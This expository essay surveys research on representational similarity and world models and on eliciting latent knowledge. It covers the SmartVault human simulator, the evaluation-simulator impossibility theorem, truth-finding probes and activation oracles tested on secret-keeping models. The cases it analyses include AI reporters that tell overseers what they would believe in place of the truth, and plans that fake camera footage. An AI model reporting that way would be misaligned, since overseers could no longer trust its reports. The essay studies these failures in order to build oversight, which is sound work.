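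Their construction permutes the output vectors and then lengthens them. In the vault example, suppose a network with M = 2 predicts which of four pictures the camera will send next: a diamond, an empty pedestal, a guard or darkness. Their unembeddings have length ρ and point east, north, west and south, respectively. When the network predicts a picture, its embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as that picture's unembedding. A second network is identical except that the directions for the empty pedestal and the guard are swapped.

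When both networks expect a diamond, they give it the same probability. They disagree only about the alternatives, since the first considers an empty pedestal much more likely than a guard and the second considers it much less likely. KL weights each disagreement by its probability, and here it equals

ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ)),

whichever picture the networks expect. This is 0.13 nats when ρ = 3 and 0.00045 when ρ = 10. The embeddings don't depend on ρ at all, and no linear map turns one set into the other. In the first network the embeddings for the diamond and the guard are opposites, so they add up to zero, and a linear map would keep their sum at zero. In the second network they are at right angles.

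A common measure of linear similarity is the *mean canonical correlation*. It matches directions in one representation with the directions in the other that correlate with them best, and averages the correlations. It is 1 when each representation is an invertible linear function of the other. In this example, it is 0.5 for every ρ if the four pictures are equally common. Nielsen and colleagues built a more extreme case, in which increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced KL from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

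The same construction applies to training. If every training example has a single correct answer, two networks can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect score while their embeddings remain far from linearly related.

Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one network the truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other it lay between the automobiles and the horses. The mean canonical correlation between the two networks' embeddings was 0.55. The clusters changed places much as in the proof, but the KL divergence between the networks' predictions was about 1.1 nats, which isn't small. The experiment therefore shows that networks with nearly equal test losses can have different internal representations, but not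 that networks with nearly equal predictions can.

As a remedy, they proposed a new distance between predictions, based on how much the differences between the two models' log-probabilities vary across inputs and outputs. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, measured from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the embedding dimension. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires ε below 0.25 for M = 2 and below about 0.00012 for M = 4,096. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart.

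Trained networks may be more alike than the theorem guarantees. In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to sort points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. They kept only the networks that were more than 90% accurate, which for four classes excluded just one network, of the narrowest width. The new distance between wider networks was smaller on average and varied less, and their representations were more similar. This suggests that large trained networks tend not to resemble the constructions in the proof, though a task with two-dimensional inputs is weak evidence about language models.

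### Comparing logits instead of probabilities

A simpler distance appears in a sequel, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026). After shifting each model's logits so that they average zero for every input, write u(x) for the list of logits. The *logit distance* is the root mean square difference between the two lists:

d_logit² = E‖u(x) − u′(x)‖².

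It treats all outputs equally, however improbable they are. In the example with four pictures, it equals ρ√2, so it grows from 4.2 to 14.1 as ρ goes from 3 to 10, while KL falls almost to zero.

A small logit distance does guarantee similar embeddings:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d_logit²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the M directions they occupy. In the example μ is ρ², so the bound is 1 − 2ρ²/(2ρ²) = 0, and the true value is 0.5. If ρ were 10 and the logit distance only 1, the correlation would have to be at least 0.995.

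KL can control the logit distance if no output is too improbable. When both models give every output a probability of at least τ, for some τ below 1/3,

d_logit² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ)·KL.

Suppose τ is 0.00001 and KL is 0.001 nats, which most people would call a very close match. Then (ln τ)² is about 132.5, and the bound is 4 × 132.5 × 100,000 × 0.001, or about 53,000. This bound is uninformative for a ten-class classifier, because the lower limit on the probabilities already keeps the squared distance below about 5,300, whatever the KL is. To bring the bound down to 1, KL would have to be below 0.00000002. The problem is worse for language models, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 0.00002, and many tokens are far less likely than that. A better proof probably wouldn't tighten the bound much, since Nielsen and colleagues show that its dependence on τ is close to the best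 possible.

### What a student network copies

Engineers often train a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". This is called *distillation*, and it usually minimises the KL between their predictions. Nielsen and colleagues compared students trained with this KL objective with students trained to match the teacher's logits. They used a synthetic task with seven classes, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and artificial bird images in 33 classes. Each bird image also has one of 33 labelled attributes, such as crest colour, and the teacher learned to represent both the attributes and the classes. The logit-trained students in the table minimised the absolute differences between their logits and the teacher's.

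| Task | Student's training | Accuracy on classes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Accuracy on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL | 0.999 | 0.58 | |
| Synthetic | Logits | 0.999 | 0.999 | |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.48 | 0.52 | |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits | 0.49 | 0.77 | |
| Birds | KL | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Birds | Logits | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The last column shows how well a linear classifier could read the attribute from the student's embedding. The teacher scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.03. The KL-trained student named the birds slightly better than the teacher (0.93 against 0.91) but lost almost everything a linear classifier could use to find the attribute. This fits the theory, because an attribute that hardly affects which class is most likely can still affect the relative odds of the unlikely classes, and KL gives those odds very little weight.

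However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of matching representations from the effect of matching predictions. On the synthetic task and the bird data, the logit-trained students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL than the students trained to minimise KL. Some of the difference may therefore come from how easily each objective can be optimised. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of matching logits, which is that the student also learns any noise in the teacher's logits for unlikely outputs.

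The theorems concern only the last layer, and the main ones require both models to have the same embedding dimension and more outputs than embedding dimensions. Large vocabularies usually satisfy the second requirement, but Nielsen and colleagues did not experiment on language models.

Even if two networks' representations were perfectly similar, they could still represent different objects. A network trained on pictures from model A of the vault and one trained on pictures from model B could end up with identical weights, but the same direction in the embedding would track the diamond in one vault and the screen in the other.

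### Good directions from a bad map

Some networks predict very well on ordinary tests without having learned a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied worlds that work like a *deterministic finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many states in which each symbol leads to exactly one next state. They proved that a network that always predicts exactly which symbols are allowed next has recovered the automaton, in the sense that it accepts the same sequences, but a network that is almost always right may not have.

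One example is a variant of Connect Four with seven columns, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, will nearly always make a legal move if the columns are tall. With 1,000 rows, its move is legal in more than 99% of states.

They therefore designed two tests that use longer continuations. The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are valid after one but not the other.

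Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Both proposed a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and the shortest-route network found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. But on the compression test, where a perfect model scores 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. When they reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors don't explain this, because directions from the true map with errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate reconstruction.

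The faults matter when something unexpected happens. When an adversary replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% of turns it fell to 6%. The random-walk network still completed 97% of its journeys when random detours replaced half of its turns. Similarly, a network trained on championship games of the board game Othello failed as soon as it was forced off its usual path, while one trained on synthetic games still played almost perfectly.

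A long enough test can distinguish these networks from the true map, so they are not observationally equivalent to it. They show that predictions can be close to perfect on average over typical next steps but badly wrong for unusual sequences, which is a problem for any agent that might choose an unusual plan. The scores also depend on the probability below which a turn counts as forbidden, which was 1% in the main tests. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such thresholds as sensitive and develops a method that avoids them.

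### Planets without gravity

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how networks apply what they have learned to a new task. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for a formula that described its predictions.

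In Newton's law, the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The network's answers produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was close to Newton's, and three didn't include the distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law.

Part of this test is arguably unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a network can learn very little about that mass from the orbits, even though the force is proportional to it. The comparison model received the mass directly. But the lack of information about mass doesn't explain why the formulas change from sample to sample or leave out the distance, which the network can work out from the positions in its input.

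Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict Othello moves and trained it further to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. Further tests indicated that the networks treat different positions alike when the same moves are legal in both. This grouping keeps all the information needed to predict whether the next move is legal, but it can lose information about which player has more pieces.

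### One picture from two networks

Two networks can be compared on every possible input only if the task is small. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces one image, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Each internal unit also produces an image, so a person can see how the network builds up the result.

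Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolve through an open-ended search instead of towards a fixed target. The researchers rewrote it in a standard layered form without changing what it computes, then trained a second network to draw the same skull with ordinary gradient-based training. The two networks' internal images were very different. The evolved network came close to having a single, separate mechanism for each feature of the picture. The trained network had what the researchers call a *fractured entangled representation*, in which several disconnected parts do the same job and unrelated features interfere with each other.

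The difference appears when somebody alters the weights. Changes to the evolved network tend to vary a recognisable feature of the picture, while changes to the other network do this much less reliably. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that fractured representations could make large models worse at generalising and learning new things, though a network that draws one skull is only a loose analogy for a language model. The experiment does show that networks people have actually produced, and not only those constructed for a proof, can behave identically while being organised very differently inside.

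### Do capable models converge?

John Wentworth hopes that even an alien would recognise the concept of a tree. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed an empirical counterpart, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, under which networks' representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

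Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the evidence was an artefact of network size. With a fixed number of test items, some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated representations. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to score well by chance.

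To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the test items to pair each image with the wrong caption, then recalculated the score, repeating the search for the best layer. They did this many times to estimate the score expected by chance, and counted only the amount above it. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images.

The result depended on how similarity was measured. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the overall arrangement of the items, and its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. *Mutual nearest neighbours* counts how many of each item's ten closest items are the same in both models, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, models agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and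 colleagues call this weaker kind of convergence "Aristotelian" and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours.

The correction is now in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the way it treats the best match over layers can make the trend in overall similarity disappear, so whether the whole arrangement converges remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of score differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

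Shared architecture could also explain some of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between models with random weights. On this measure, training made the models less alike. The comparison needs some caution because Gröger and colleagues found that size inflates CKA, among other scores. The trained models also disagreed in their reasoning more than their similar representations of the input would suggest.

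Researchers who accept that trained networks' representations converge don't agree on what they converge to, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). The paper also points out that similarity scores depend on the test items as well as on the models. Most tests so far use images and text that a network receives passively. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in networks that predict the effects of actions, which are the closest to an agent's world model.

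## Why does eliciting latent knowledge face the same difficulty?

A network that predicts pictures of the vault may well track the diamond in its internal state, but the owner can't use that information until someone translates it into an answer she can understand. The obvious way to do this is to train the network to answer questions, but training has to reward some answers over others, and the person giving the rewards sees only the pictures.

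### A predictor and a reporter

In Christiano and colleagues' SmartVault example, a network called the *predictor* takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. A planning program tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the vault's owner adds a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in English, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

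The person training the reporter can use only questions she can answer herself. She lets a weak AI run the vault. The AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone can see it on the video. She rewards the reporter when it matches her answers, and hopes it will answer just as well about plans she can't follow.

Two different reporters would get a perfect score. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and reports what they imply. The *human simulator* takes the actions and the predicted video, and predicts what a person who saw them would conclude. In training the person is always right, so the two reporters give the same answers. They disagree when a plan hides a theft from the camera, because the simulator then reports that the diamond is safe. If instead the owner makes one mistake in her training answers, the simulator scores better, because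 it reproduces her mistake.

The two reporters give the same training answers, just as models A and B predict the same pictures. Any distance between reporters that depends only on their training answers is therefore zero for this pair, even though only one of them would protect the diamond.

### Two maps between world models

Let W = (S, P, Ω, O) be the owner's world model and W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′) the machine's. The direct translator uses a map c from S′ to S, which takes each of the machine's histories to the human history that describes the same events. (De Blanc's φ had the same job.) The human simulator also translates, in effect, but by a longer route:

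c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

The formula takes the machine's history s′, generates the video O′(s′), and uses Bayes' rule as the owner would to infer what happened. The result is a probability distribution over human histories. Because the formula uses s′ only to generate the video, two machine histories with the same video always get the same translation.

Suppose the owner's prior gives probability 0.9 to a real diamond in view, 0.001 to a missing diamond with a faked picture, and 0.099 to an empty pedestal in view. Let REAL′ and FAKE′ be the machine's histories for the first two cases. The map c keeps them apart. Under c*, both become "real" with probability

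0.9/(0.9 + 0.001) ≈ 0.999,

even if the machine planned the fake itself. The owner's model does include faked pictures, so the error doesn't come from a missing concept.

The intended map c can lose information too. If the owner had no concept of bacteria, c would turn a lung infection into unexplained coughing. A plan might likewise depend on tiny machines that her model can't describe. This is arguably less dangerous than it sounds, because events she can't describe will harm her only through consequences she can describe, such as the diamond leaving the vault, and c preserves those. This argument assumes that the machine has worked out the consequences itself.

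### What planning does to a rare error

In ordinary use the human simulator would be an excellent reporter, because under the owner's prior only one in 901 diamond videos is fake. Planning changes this, as it did for the agent that valued the pictures. Suppose the program compares two similar plans and chooses the one with the higher reported probability that the diamond is safe.

| Plan | Probability of a diamond video | Score using c* | Score using c |
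|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the pedestal | 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.9 |
| Remove the diamond and put up a screen | 1 | 0.999 | 0 |

With c*, each score is 0.999 times the probability of a diamond video. The owner added a reporter so that the program would pursue a value defined on latents, but with the human simulator as the reporter, the program again pursues a value defined on observations. With c, the screen does not raise the program's score.

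### Better labels and more sensors

An extra sensor makes O and O′ more detailed, so fewer machine histories share a record and c* agrees with c more often. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. The owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own AI, and the method would fail whenever the AI found a plan that made all their readings misleading.

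She could ask AI helpers to design the sensors. If the sensors became intricate enough, simulating their readings might take more computation than translating directly, and training might then favour the translator. But she would need to know what a sensor she doesn't understand implies about the diamond, and she would have to ask a reporter that too. The simulator may also not need the details of each sensor. If the helpers only ever build smaller cameras, it can use a rule about the smallest thing a camera can detect.

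Another possibility is to collect better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then label the video truthfully. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. With truthful labels, a reporter that imitates this observer would lose points. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws would not lose points, even though it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

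AI assistants could teach the operator that physics, but training a network to predict something may take much less compute than training one that can also explain it. With any fixed amount of compute, the predictor might therefore learn things that the assistants can't teach.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

Training can also favour one reporter over another because of the reporter's internal structure. The human simulator has to contain the owner's whole world model, whereas the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity might therefore select the translator. But the owner's model has a fixed size, and the definitions may get longer as the predictor grows. The definition of "diamond" would be fairly short for a predictor that described rooms in terms of rigid bodies, longer for one that used atoms, and longer still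 for one that used quantum fields.

A penalty on computing time is more promising. The predictor has already done the hard inference, so the translator can look up the result, while the simulator has to do inference in the human model. Christiano and colleagues object that the simulator's inference may not be hard for the questions used in training, and that looking things up in a predictor with 10¹³ variables also takes significant computing time. They think a clever choice of training questions might still give the translator a lasting advantage.

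*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The predicted video comes last, so a reporter that depends on it would be penalised. If a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the rip appears on the video. Suppose instead that a very careful robber tampers with the camera first, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point the predictor hasn't yet determined whether he will steal it, but it has determined that the owner will believe it is safe. A reporter that stops at the first sign that the diamond is safe, or that the owner will think so, will answer early, and wrongly if he then steals it.

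These are again worst cases, not forecasts. In 2021, Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in every such case.

### Should nearby states have nearby translations?

The human simulator considers each video separately, so one idea is to compare its answers across similar cases. REAL′ resembles histories in which the diamond sits slightly to one side, and FAKE′ resembles histories in which the screen is slightly crooked and its edge shows. The map c* sends FAKE′ to "real" with probability 0.999 but sends its neighbour with the visible edge to "fake", so a small change in the history reverses the answer. The map c sends both to "fake".

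A precise version of this idea uses changes described in ordinary language, such as "the screen slips a few inches". Write f(t, s) for the result of applying change t to the human history s, and f′(t, s′) for the result of applying it to the machine's history s′. Then require

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

Making the change and then translating should give the same result as doing the two in the opposite order. The map c passes this test, but c* fails it when s′ = FAKE′ and the change is that the screen slips. If we make the change first, the edge of the screen shows, and c* returns "fake". If we translate first, c* returns a real diamond with probability 0.999, and there is no screen to slip, so the result is still "real".

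The owner knows what a slipping screen does in her own model, but f′ is hard to find because it acts on internal states of the machine that nobody can read. If training has to learn f′ together with the translation, it can produce an f′ that lets c* pass. For example, f′ could translate the machine's history with c*, make the change in the owner's model, and return some machine history that would produce the resulting video. With this f′, "the screen slips" turns FAKE′ into a history whose video shows a safe diamond, and c* passes almost perfectly.

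One could avoid f′ by calling two of the machine's histories close if few of the numbers that describe them differ, but this assumes that the machine stores histories in such a way that changing a few numbers makes what a human would consider a small change.

### Interpretations are cheap

Even if the reporter were guaranteed to translate and never simulate a person, it might not translate as the owner intends. We can treat the owner's training answers as sentences in a formal language, and the predictor's internal features as the things those sentences might be about. An *interpretation* assigns a feature to each word, and a sentence is true under an interpretation if it holds of the assigned features. Training searches for an interpretation that makes the owner's sentences true, and there may be many besides the one she intends.

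Some features match the owner's labels only by chance. Suppose the predictor has a million irrelevant features, each on or off at random in every video, and the owner has labelled ten videos. About 1,000 of these features will match all ten of her labels for "diamond". With 40 labelled videos, the expected number of chance matches falls to about one in a million. But the feature "the camera shows a diamond" will match however many videos she labels, because she labels them from what the camera shows.

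Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. So a reporter could even work out what the owner would answer and then choose meanings that make the answer true of the predictor's features. This is Newman's objection to Russell again, with the predictor's features in place of the external world.

Researchers who study the insides of networks might help by grading the reporter's answers about what particular parts of the predictor represent. They could also use the predictor's training history. The word "Neptune" refers to its planet partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846, and researchers who saw a feature first appear when the predictor learned about diamonds would have a similar reason to label it "diamond". The reporter would still copy any systematic mistakes the researchers made.

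### The impossibility theorem

In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem about this problem using *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs with nodes for chance events, an agent's decisions and its utility. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can see when it decides. In the vault example, whether the diamond is present (Y) affects the picture. The agent sees the picture and a question, then gives an answer D. An evaluator E rewards the answer if it matches the evaluator's best guess. The developers can't observe Y, so no arrow runs directly from Y to the reward.

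An answer is *truthful* if it equals Y, and *honest* if it is the value the agent's own model makes most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the truthful and honest answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding truthful answers would then also reward honest ones, if the evaluator could always recognise the truth.

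Their Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict. Suppose the agent can read the scale under the pedestal, the evaluator can't, and a few training videos show a fake. When the picture shows a diamond and the scale reads "light", the agent's best guess is that the diamond is gone, but the evaluator will reward it for saying the diamond is there. Every agent that does as well as possible in training therefore gives the dishonest answer. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*, since the evaluator need not be human. Random mistakes do less harm, because the agent can't anticipate them. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answers affect only its reward.

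According to Theorem 5.2, training may produce the evaluation simulator even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, if it would make some elsewhere. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. Both lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, so an agent that always pursues the second gets a perfect training score but answers wrongly whenever the evaluator would.

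The theorem assumes that the training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that perform equally well in training, so for all the developers know, it may produce any of them. One could object that this nearly assumes the conclusion. The theorem's main content is the proof that the two goals are indistinguishable in training, and it gives no probability that training will find the wrong one. A method that reliably favours simple or fast reporters might not be indifferent, but someone would have to show that it favours the honest reporter.

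Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, with the same meanings, so no map c is needed. This assumption leaves out ontology mismatch, which Christiano and colleagues consider a central part of the problem. But it also makes the negative result stronger, because the difficulty remains even when translation is trivial, as it does with models A and B.

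*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method that relies on how models generalise. Developers would vary the quality of oversight during training and tell the language model how good the oversight is, so that they can later ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. No ideal evaluator takes part in the training, however, so the feedback alone doesn't determine what the model will do when asked for those answers.

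The theorem concerns feedback that depends only on an agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on the agent's internals to future work.

### Looking for truth in the activations

Examining internals may help here, though it didn't help with models A and B, whose tables can be identical. REAL′ and FAKE′ are two states of the same machine, so if the machine distinguishes them, its *activations*, the numbers its internal units take while it runs, must differ somewhere.

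In 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for truth in a language model's activations without labels. For each question, it records the activations once with "Yes" appended and once with "No". It subtracts the "Yes" group's average from the "Yes" activations and the "No" group's average from the "No" activations, then looks for a direction in which the two answers to each question get confident and opposite scores. True and false answers should score this way, since exactly one of the two is correct.

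Many other features behave this way. For example, if the prompt mentions a character with an opinion, exactly one of the two answers agrees with her. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can find this kind of feature instead of truth (recounted in Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*).

Canavan and colleagues repeated the test with more methods, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model. They gave it pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and had a character endorse one at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 and a change of tense by less than 2. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers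 matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods seem to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

One of their tests resembles the owner's plan of training on easy cases. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. The probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama and 67% of the time with the smaller model, where guessing would give 50%. Training on easy cases therefore carried over quite well with the larger model, but the result would be hard to rely on without labelled malicious commands to check it against.

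The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A method equally confident about both would get 50%. No method that lacked labels for the task itself reached 60%, even though some separated right from wrong solutions well.

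### Asking another model

A newer approach trains a second model to read the first one's activations and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the language model they want to study. They give the copy a question in English, then take activations from partway through the original, rescale them, and add them to the copy's activations near its first layers. They train these *activation oracles* on about a million examples. The examples include questions about hidden instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

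The oracles were also tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models were trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle produced the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the corresponding scores were 59% and 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, though, a method that only prompted the model outperformed the oracle.

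The original problem still partly applies to these results, because an oracle is also a reporter trained on questions whose answers its trainers know. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a shortcut that looks very much like c*, in which an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text alone. Such an oracle would do well on most tests without reporting anything the text didn't already show.

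One test by Karvonen and colleagues rules this shortcut out. They trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods, and then gave each model a prompt containing only a name. The oracles for three open-weight models identified the facts about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So the oracles read some knowledge that isn't in the text. The open-weight models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so they may not store the facts in a form that is easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and don't indicate uncertainty.

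Researchers have begun to ask oracles about beliefs that a model doesn't state. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is being tested or is in real use, and presents the two options in both orders in case the oracle favours the one it read last. Training an oracle further on the models it is asked about won't necessarily make its answers more reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activations from models that hide a secret word can develop blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle had a blind spot for theft, the vault's owner couldn't rely on it to detect one, and she might not discover the problem until the diamond had been stolen.
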